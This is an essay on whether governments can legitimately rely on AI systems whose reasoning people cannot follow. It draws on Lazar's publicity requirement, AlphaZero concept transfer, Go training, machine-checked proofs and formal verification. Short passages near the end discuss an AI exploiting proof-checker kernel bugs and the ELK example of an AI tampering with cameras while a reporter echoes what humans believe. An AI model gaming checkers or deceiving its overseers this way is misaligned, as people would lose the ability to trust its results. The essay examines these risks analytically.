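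The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanations are owed mainly to the public as a whole. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. Even when used well, power threatens people's freedom, their equal standing and their joint control over their society. So besides achieving good results, those in power must follow proper procedures and have the people's authorisation, and people must be able to tell whether they do. Lazar calls this last condition the publicity requirement, and concludes that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions.

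To support the requirement, Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws, tells them individually and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The resident cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey. The town failed to give these residents authority because it appointed them in secret.

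Lazar thinks that any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike and who authorised it, without having to understand the technical details. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated scheme that sent Australians thousands of notices to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's incomes over time. To use invented figures, someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly while out of work. Once the rule was public, people could see what was wrong with it without reading the code.

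An incomprehensible system could meet some of these demands. A city could publish what data the system uses and who approved it. Testers could change the race in an applicant's file to see whether the result changes, though Lazar warns that systems can often infer race from other facts. But such a system could not meet Lazar's demands for rules that people can understand in advance and evidence that it decides for the right reasons. Lazar argues that people are not governed legitimately if it is impossible for them to determine whether they are.

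Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari also tie democratic legitimacy to publicity. As Abiri summarises their view, an authority must connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way accessible to those affected. This test seems stricter than Lazar's because a refused family would need to see how the rules led to their own refusal, whereas an authority can often meet Lazar's test by explaining how a system works in general. Both tests have something in common with John Rawls's idea of public reason, according to which political power needs justifications that all citizens can follow.

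### The treatment that works

Lazar considers a counterexample from medicine. Suppose a patient has a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that has proved to work better, although nobody knows why. Most people would choose the second. If results matter more than explanations when someone's life is at stake, perhaps they should in government too.

Lazar first replies that this argument would justify too much. A wise and kind dictator might also get good results, but people would still have reason to overthrow him. Lazar also replies that medicine is unusual. Researchers can test treatments in trials, patients usually have good grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. Governments often lack all three advantages. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a tool predicts another arrest, nobody can learn what that defendant would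 have done if released.

The second reply is weaker against the kind of system discussed here, which shares people's interests and makes some decisions that could be tested. A city could toss a coin for each vacant flat to decide whether the system or an official picks the tenant, then see how the families are doing five years later. The city would still have to decide what counts as doing well, which patients and doctors seldom argue about. A family also cannot opt out of its city's housing allocation the way a patient can refuse the mysterious treatment.

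The argument therefore depends mostly on the reply about the dictator, which persuades only if governing oneself has value apart from its results. Lazar compares someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the first person is less self-determining, and that the same would be true of a society that relied on an oracle. This is plausible, but it does not show how much improvement in housing a society should give up to understand its decisions. Lazar accepts that a valuable enough goal could justify power that fails these tests, provided nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable.

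### Judges who rationalise

Another objection is that people don't know why human judges decide as they do either. Judges may decide by instinct and find reasons afterwards, so it looks unfair to demand more of a machine. Loomis's case might be an example. At sentencing, the judge named the risk scores as one reason to rule out probation, but when Loomis later challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been the same without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. It may well be true, but nobody can check it, and the judge might not know either.

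Lazar replies that public explanations show what procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they had the authority to decide, none of which depends on knowing what they were really thinking. In Loomis's case, the higher court could check whether his criminal record and his history on supervision supported the sentence, whatever the judge's real motives. Stated reasons also let the next defendant with a similar record ask for similar treatment.

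But if that is all people ask of judges, a superintelligence could provide it too. It could weigh thousands of considerations and then write a two-page opinion that got the facts right, cited the correct rules and would survive any appeal. The opinion would not satisfy the Court of Justice of the European Union, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and a defender of the system could fairly call that requirement a double standard.

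There is still a good reason to trust the judge's opinion more. Written reasons restrain judges partly because judges are not very good at inventing them. A judge who wants to impose an outrageous sentence will usually struggle to defend it in terms that other lawyers accept. A superintelligence might be able to write a convincing opinion for either side of almost any case, so a convincing opinion would be weak evidence that its decision was right. A court could test for this by asking the system to argue for the opposite result. If the second opinion was as convincing as the first, the court would know that something other than the stated reasons had settled the case, but it still would not know what that was.

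## AlphaZero's chess ideas and the grandmasters who studied them

If a system can write a convincing defence of any decision, people might do better to learn its ideas and judge the decision for themselves. Chess players have tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, so some of the ideas behind its play might be new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

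### Finding an idea in the network

AlphaZero has a neural network that rates positions and proposes moves, and a search that explores where those moves lead. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept, like the features described earlier, is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers.

To find one, they compare two continuations from AlphaZero's search, the line it judged best and a worse line it rejected. The network produces a list of numbers for every position along the way. Call the list z⁺ on the better line and z⁻ on the worse one, and let t count the moves. The researchers look for a direction v such that

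v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the strength of the concept in that position. In a made-up example with three numbers, v is (1, 0, −1). If the list is (3, 5, 1) on the better line and (2, 9, 2) on the worse line, the strengths are 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 2 = 0, so AlphaZero chose the line with more of the concept. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

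Each list the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers, so many directions would fit. The researchers pick the direction whose entries have the smallest total, ignoring signs, which sets most entries to zero and leaves out irrelevant information. They also compare against worse lines that branch off later, which rules out more directions.

To avoid ideas that every club player has, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale. On that scale, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

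expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The stronger version would therefore score about 61% against the weaker one, so an idea that distinguished the two was probably one AlphaZero learned late in its training.

### Keeping what is new and what a student can learn

A direction found this way could still represent a familiar idea or fit only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected positions in which the same direction accounted for AlphaZero's choice. The student agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. The researchers trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

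For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than it had with the concept examples. After 50 passes through a small set of those examples, the student played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

Next came a test of novelty. The researchers derived one set of basic patterns from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and another from its activity on grandmasters' games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set:

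novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

If the human patterns left an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's left 0.2, the novelty would be 0.3. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive however many patterns were used. Passing shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It doesn't quite show that no person ever had the idea, because a grandmaster could have thought of it and never found a chance to play it.

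The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those left. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both.

The 97.6% of concepts that the study rejected are not necessarily beyond teaching. Many may have been too easy, since the paper attributes the loss to the requirement that the student start with so little agreement. Others may have been quirks of one position, and some may have been real ideas that no student could pick up from examples. The study kept only concepts that a student could learn, so it cannot show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could never learn. The student was also a network of AlphaZero's own design, which might easily learn things that a person could not.

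### The grandmasters' scores

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles built on three or four concepts, with a different set of concepts for each player. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

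| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, but the third solved only two more puzzles and the fourth only one more. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain could more easily be due to luck than the paper's figure suggests.

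The study also had no control group. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took the second test without studying anything, although the researchers had made that kind of comparison for the student network. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only to look for odd moves, which would help on any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept.

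In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero sends the bishop further forward, Black pushes a pawn to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour has drawn the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and has the better game. Without that pawn move, AlphaZero would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards, and described another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept as "not natural".

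Schut and colleagues cannot say exactly what unites the puzzles for a concept, and the players had no written rule to learn. They gained something closer to a skill than an explanation. A housing official who studied a system's past decisions might likewise learn to sense which family it would choose, but still have no reason to give in the letter of refusal. Even these players, who were in the top 0.004% in the world, still missed about half the puzzles after studying. If ideas in housing policy were as hard, a few experts might learn them and everyone else would have to trust those experts.

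### Go after AlphaGo

Professional players of Go, a board game about surrounding territory, have trained with programs stronger than they are for almost a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In the second game it played the now-famous move 37, which it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Free programs of similar strength followed in 2017, and professionals began to train with them.

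Professionals' play improved after the first free program came out. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals with a program's preferred moves, scoring each by how much it changed the estimated chance of winning. A move that lowers a player's chance from 55% to 52% loses three percentage points. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the average move improved by more than half a point within a year of the program's release and by about two points within two years, after which the gains levelled off. Younger players improved the most.

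The review also describes a natural experiment that includes a comparison the chess study lacks. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

Using a program to grade people who train with that sort of program is somewhat circular, but *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also checks the grades against who won. Across nearly a million moves in games between people, winners' moves fell short of the program's by 3.43 points on average and losers' by 3.88. The difference is small, but it suggests that moves the program rates highly help people beat each other.

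Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether players had improved just by memorising the program's openings. They looked at moves 21 to 50, because after about move 20 nearly every position is new to the player and there is no memorised answer to recall. Those moves improved too, so players had learned something they could apply to new positions.

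The same research found that players tried more new moves after 2017, and that novelty was associated with better play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found much less change in how games begin. The mix of opening moves shifted sharply in 2018, then returned to its earlier pace of change, and no new families of openings appeared. Young professionals changed the openings far more in the 1930s, without any machine. Players after AlphaGo seem to have found new moves mostly within openings they already used.

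Players also often copy AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, now matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time, according to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Professionals train to reproduce the program's moves "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them", in the words of *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*. In a 2026 thread on the chess forum TalkChess, the user towforce quotes Lee Sedol's complaint, from the same article, that playing "from an answer key" is no longer art. But Lee also said that Go shows people improving faster the more they understand and learn from AI, as Jang (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Financial News*.

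Professional Go players are a small community that defers to programs it only partly understands, and before that it deferred to people. Beheim describes how, in 1996, the great player Go Seigen criticised a move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable record of wins. Professionals soon stopped playing it. Go Seigen, however, could explain his objection to colleagues. The programs have a better record but explain less, and players have accepted that. They lose little by this because they can test any advice by playing a game.

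Human Go players have learned from the programs but are still weaker than them. Beheim notes that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a person 1,285 points behind could expect to win about one game in 1,600. In July 2026 Shin beat the program KataGo by two games to one, Kang (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. But according to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), he began at least the first two games with an advantage of two stones, worth about 17 points of territory, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game despite these advantages.

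### Whether concepts grow stranger

AlphaZero and KataGo are each strong at one game. It matters a great deal whether the concepts of a system that could run a country would be harder for people to learn than the concepts of these two.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah expects AI systems' concepts to be "still crisp but now quite alien" once the systems pass roughly human ability. Evan Hubinger reported this forecast in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As models improve further, up to roughly human ability, their concepts become clearer. Olah had seen this in image recognition, where a stronger network was easier to interpret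 than a weaker one. Hubinger thinks people might be able to understand AI concepts for longer if other AI systems helped.

Two hypotheses suggest convergence instead. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, because only some ways of summarising it are useful. For example, a student and a superintelligence predicting how a gas will behave would both do well to track its temperature and ignore the paths of individual molecules. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

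The Platonic hypothesis compares networks with one another, not with people. Even if all the strongest networks converged on the same concepts, people might still find those concepts alien. Only Wentworth's hypothesis, if it holds for the concepts that matter in government, gives people much reason to expect they could learn them.

Board games offer some evidence for both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be detected in AlphaZero's network, although its training did not reward playing like a person. Wentworth would predict this. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), DeepMind's David Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, over 40 days of training in Go, first rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then found variations that people did not know. Professionals now study these variations,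 so in this case people could still learn from ideas that went beyond human knowledge.

A 2025 test appears more favourable to Olah. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level network, which processes a position in successive layers. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. However, the test compares layers within one network, not weaker systems with stronger ones. Human concepts might fade in the last layers because those layers have to produce a move and the network has finished using the concepts. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the deeper layers contain alien concepts.

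Schut and colleagues' own figures suggest that the gap in chess is fairly small. They roughly estimated the number of concepts by counting the independent directions that the network used for each kind of game. In the layer with the largest gap, the network used 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. The count does not measure how much each direction contributes to winning, so that 5% could matter a great deal.

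None of this settles what happens when AI systems are well beyond human ability. A more direct test would take a series of increasingly strong systems and measure how many of each system's concepts people could learn, including those that a filter like Schut and colleagues' removes.

The main obstacle may be the way familiar ideas are combined, rather than strange concepts. Grandmasters knew every part of AlphaZero's plan with the bishop and the queen, including provoking weaknesses and making sacrifices, but AlphaZero combined them in a way that human principles discourage. It also puts less weight on the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between sides of the board. Even if Wentworth is entirely right about concepts, a housing system could use only considerations that any official would recognise and still be incomprehensible because it combined so many of them.

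### Teaching officials

Olah has hopes for a use of AI that depends on people learning from it. Instead of building systems that act, people would train a system to predict, look inside it to see what it had learned, and then make their own decisions with that knowledge. Olah calls this a microscope. It would keep people in charge, and they would not have to take any advice on trust. But Olah concedes that microscopes would probably lose out to systems that act for themselves. A city that waited for its officials to learn each new idea would be slower than one that let the system decide, and the officials would have to start again whenever a stronger version arrived. (Having a model put its knowledge into words is a different approach, since nobody has to acquire the skill.)

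Even a patient city government would lack most of the conditions that let grandmasters learn from AlphaZero. The rules of chess don't change in response to the players, while landlords and tenants change their behaviour when a housing policy changes. Chess players also agree on who won a game, but people can disagree about whether a city that housed more pensioners and fewer young families did well. And a player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can replay the position against a strong program as often as necessary. A city can run trials, but it cannot replay the same ten years with different tenants in the same flats.

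Schut and colleagues marked an answer correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because AlphaZero's moves win games. A city could copy the method by giving officials old cases to decide, showing them the system's choices, and then testing them on new cases. An official whose agreement with the system rose from 25% to 47% might have learned to see what a family needs, but if the system was wrong about those needs, the official would have started to make its mistakes.

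## The Riemann hypothesis and proofs too long to read

People can sometimes check a system's answer without knowing how the system reached it, instead of learning to decide as it does. Mathematicians did this in November 2026 with a proof that nobody had read.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this is the best control over the error that anyone could have. Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

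ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, either s is a negative even number or its real part is ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Alpöge had guided the work for months, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". There was no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Mathlib, Lean's main library, at 2.5 million lines by over 700 contributors, so the proof is nearly seven times as long.

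Alpöge first said the paper was missing because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. The joke didn't make the proof less credible, because nobody had to take Alpöge's word for it. Dozens of people ran the code themselves, and a day after the release the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

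### How a proof checker works

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can test each one against fixed rules. Here is a very short piece of one:

1. 2026 is even.
2. If 2026 is even, then 2026² is even.
3. Therefore 2026² is even.

One of the rules allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". To test line 3, the checker compares line 1 with the first half of line 2, and line 3 with the second half. This comparison does not require understanding what an even number is. If line 1 were about 2027, the checker would reject the step. Lines 1 and 2 need proofs too, and those proofs rest on others, back to a few axioms that everyone accepts at the start.

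Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running such checks on the whole proof at the University of Waterloo. The result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind it and found no errors.

Verification by the checker is better evidence than a track record. The checker tests only this proof, so the theorem would be just as certain if every other proof Claude had written were wrong.

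A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had spent months reading it. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it, as Vakil noted in an update (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

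### What people still have to understand

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure it is the statement they care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

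That slip would be discovered, because a working checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone mistyped the condition so that n had to be at least 3 and also at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true whatever it claimed about n, and the checker would accept a trivial proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this. Its formal statement is short, and number theorists had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement the year before Alpöge's proof appeared, so people had settled it before Claude proved it. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly.

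Other statements take far more reading because they rely on long chains of definitions. Buzzard discusses the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement fill about 5,600 lines, which a person could read in two working days at ten seconds a line. Yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. Of 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

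People also have to trust the checker. In Lean, every proof must pass through a small program called the kernel, and a bug there could let a false theorem through. This happened in July 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a kernel bug, and an independent checker also missed the error. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first had missed.

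Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close human supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude also wrote the Riemann proof that con-leche accepted, but trust in con-leche does not depend on Claude alone, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still make it give a wrong answer, so the developers also made a version in a different programming language. Checkers written by several other people also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to pass all of them.

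An AI system might also look for such bugs instead of doing the mathematics. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked to. A stronger system might try it, which is a good reason to keep the trusted program small.

### Sixteen years or twenty-six days

Suppose someone reads the proof at ten seconds a line for eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, every day:

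17,000,000 × 10 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 5,900 days, or about 16 years

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines:

76,000 × 10 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 26 days

Rubinstein's team checked this version too, and all six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. It proves the same theorems with less than 0.5% of the original text. Alpöge had already guessed that most of the original was unnecessary.

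Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Sernau's group also posted a version meant to be more readable, which is about four times as long as the compact one. A reader of either version would still need to know the mathematics it uses. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the argument seemed to draw on the full power of two of the most demanding areas of modern number theory.

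So far the Riemann proof looks more opaque than incomprehensible. People could not follow it when it appeared, but tools have already made it much shorter, and mathematicians are still working through it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide for human readers with the help of three AI models, though it still relies on the Lean version for thirteen statements it does not prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Mathematicians may come to understand it fully, but they did not have to wait for that before believing the theorem.

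Two other results from 2026 needed less trust. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points around using polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In the example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes the map. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a map in three dimensions that disproves the conjecture. To confirm such a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can send that place back to both points. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely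 quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones at certain tasks. An AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. The proof has a Lean certificate, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

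### Knowing that without knowing why

McBurnett quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians have been in this position before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them, which nobody could realistically do by hand. Many mathematicians were uneasy about relying on the program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify the entire argument, which answered the worry about mistakes but did not provide a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

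Part of what people lose in such cases is practical, because understanding how a proof works helps mathematicians solve the next problem. In September 2026, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer would hardly change weather forecasting, and much of the question's value lay in what people might learn by working on it. Tao would like mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett).

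In *This is normal bad work*, a criticism of OpenAI's October release, Huiberts (2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which are well known. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate is not an explanation, though it seems odd to deny that there is a proof of something everyone can be sure of.

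Even when people have both a computer-checked proof and a readable explanation, the two may not match. Torres reports that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's written solution to the fluid-flow problem does not correspond to the written argument. A reader who followed every page would have understood a different proof from the one the computer checked. A city could similarly mislead a family by sending them a certificate that the housing system obeyed its rules, along with a clear explanation that has little to do with how the system decided.

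### Budgets and good policies

Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof because a small program they understood had checked it, even though they did not understand the system that produced it. A government could try the same arrangement. A powerful AI system would search for a housing plan using any method, and a simple program would reject any plan that broke a rule.

This works well for a budget. If a plan houses n families at costs c₁, c₂ and so on, and the city has B to spend, the rule is

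c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Suppose the limit is 12 million euros and the system proposes to house 1,500 families at an average cost of 7,900 euros. The total is 11.85 million, so the plan passes. A resident with a spreadsheet could confirm the total, even if nobody could follow how the system chose the 1,500 families. The program could also check that no flat goes to two families and that every family gets enough bedrooms.

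Some good plans might be hard to find but easy to check, like the Jacobian counterexample. Suppose the system found a way to house 40 more families in the same buildings through a long chain of voluntary moves. Officials might never have found this plan, but each household could confirm its own part, and a clerk could check that every flat had the right number of people.

Nobody can write a similar rule for "a good policy". A city could state part of it, such as that no family with a child may wait longer than twelve months. But a system could satisfy this rule by turning every such family away after eleven months, and the checker would accept the plan, just as it would accept a proof of the mistyped version of Fermat's theorem. A system that meant well would not do this, but then the families would be protected by its good intentions rather than by the proof.

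The city could add a rule against early refusals, then another to close the next gap. Each rule might help, but the rules could eventually become like Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions, which people could read but perhaps wouldn't. More rules also wouldn't settle the choice between the pensioner and the family with a newborn, because people disagree about what the rule should say.

Government also depends on facts in a way that pure mathematics does not. The definitions in Mathlib settle what the zeta function is, but a budget check relies on the costs in the city's records. If a builder has sent a false invoice, the city will overspend even though the sum is correct.

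### What verified software guarantees

Engineers already prove that programs obey certain rules. This used to be so slow that few attempted it on a large scale. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, in which Claude sometimes had to fix bugs it found before it could complete a proof.

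Proofs like these cover far more than testing can. Suppose a proof rules out an error for every input of 100 bytes. There are 256¹⁰⁰ such inputs, a number with 241 digits, so no one could test them all.

However, the guarantees are narrow. In one of Anthropic's examples, a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built with the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other programs people might build with the library. A program that never crashes in this way could still calculate the wrong answer.

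A city could use such proofs for the ordinary software around a housing system. They might guarantee that the software records every decision, opens only the files it is allowed to, stays within the budget and sends each refusal to an appeals officer. The family and a minister worried about being deceived would both benefit without having to understand the AI system inside. A certificate would let them rely on these limits without trusting the company that built the system.

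But the rules would leave the system a lot of choice. There are more than 10²² ways to give ten different flats to ten of 200 eligible families. If all the families cost the same to house and any of the flats would suit them, all of those plans would pass every check, including the ones in which the refused family gets a home.

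## Asking a model to report what it knows in human terms

An AI system that plans a city's housing will probably have predicted what happens to the families it refuses. A budget check doesn't reveal those predictions, but people could ask the system for them. The hard part is telling a true answer from one that only sounds right to the person asking. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The knowledge is latent because it is in the system's internal numbers and may never appear in its output. ("Knowledge" here only means that the system's representation contains the information.)

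### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions, and another searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look good whatever had happened (quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*).

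Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners still see a diamond, but the AI's model represents it as gone, because the AI has to keep track of the thief and the picture to predict the footage accurately. For example, it has to predict that the picture won't glint as a diamond would when the light moves.

To get at this information, the owners train a second program, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They collect cases where they are sure of the answer and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. The result could be a direct translator, which puts into words what the AI's model contains about the diamond. It could also be a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the same footage and gives that as its answer.

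| What happened | Camera shows | Owners' label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came in | Diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief took the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swapped the diamond for coal | Coal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took the diamond and left a picture | Diamond | "There", or no label | Gone | There |

The two reporters give the same answer in every case the owners understand. They differ only when the picture fools the owners, who then have no correct label to train on. Mistaken labels make this worse. If the owners label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in ten, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,990, so training favours the simulator.

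The reporter learns to give the answers that people reward, so it could end up telling people what they already think, even if the AI has good aims and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

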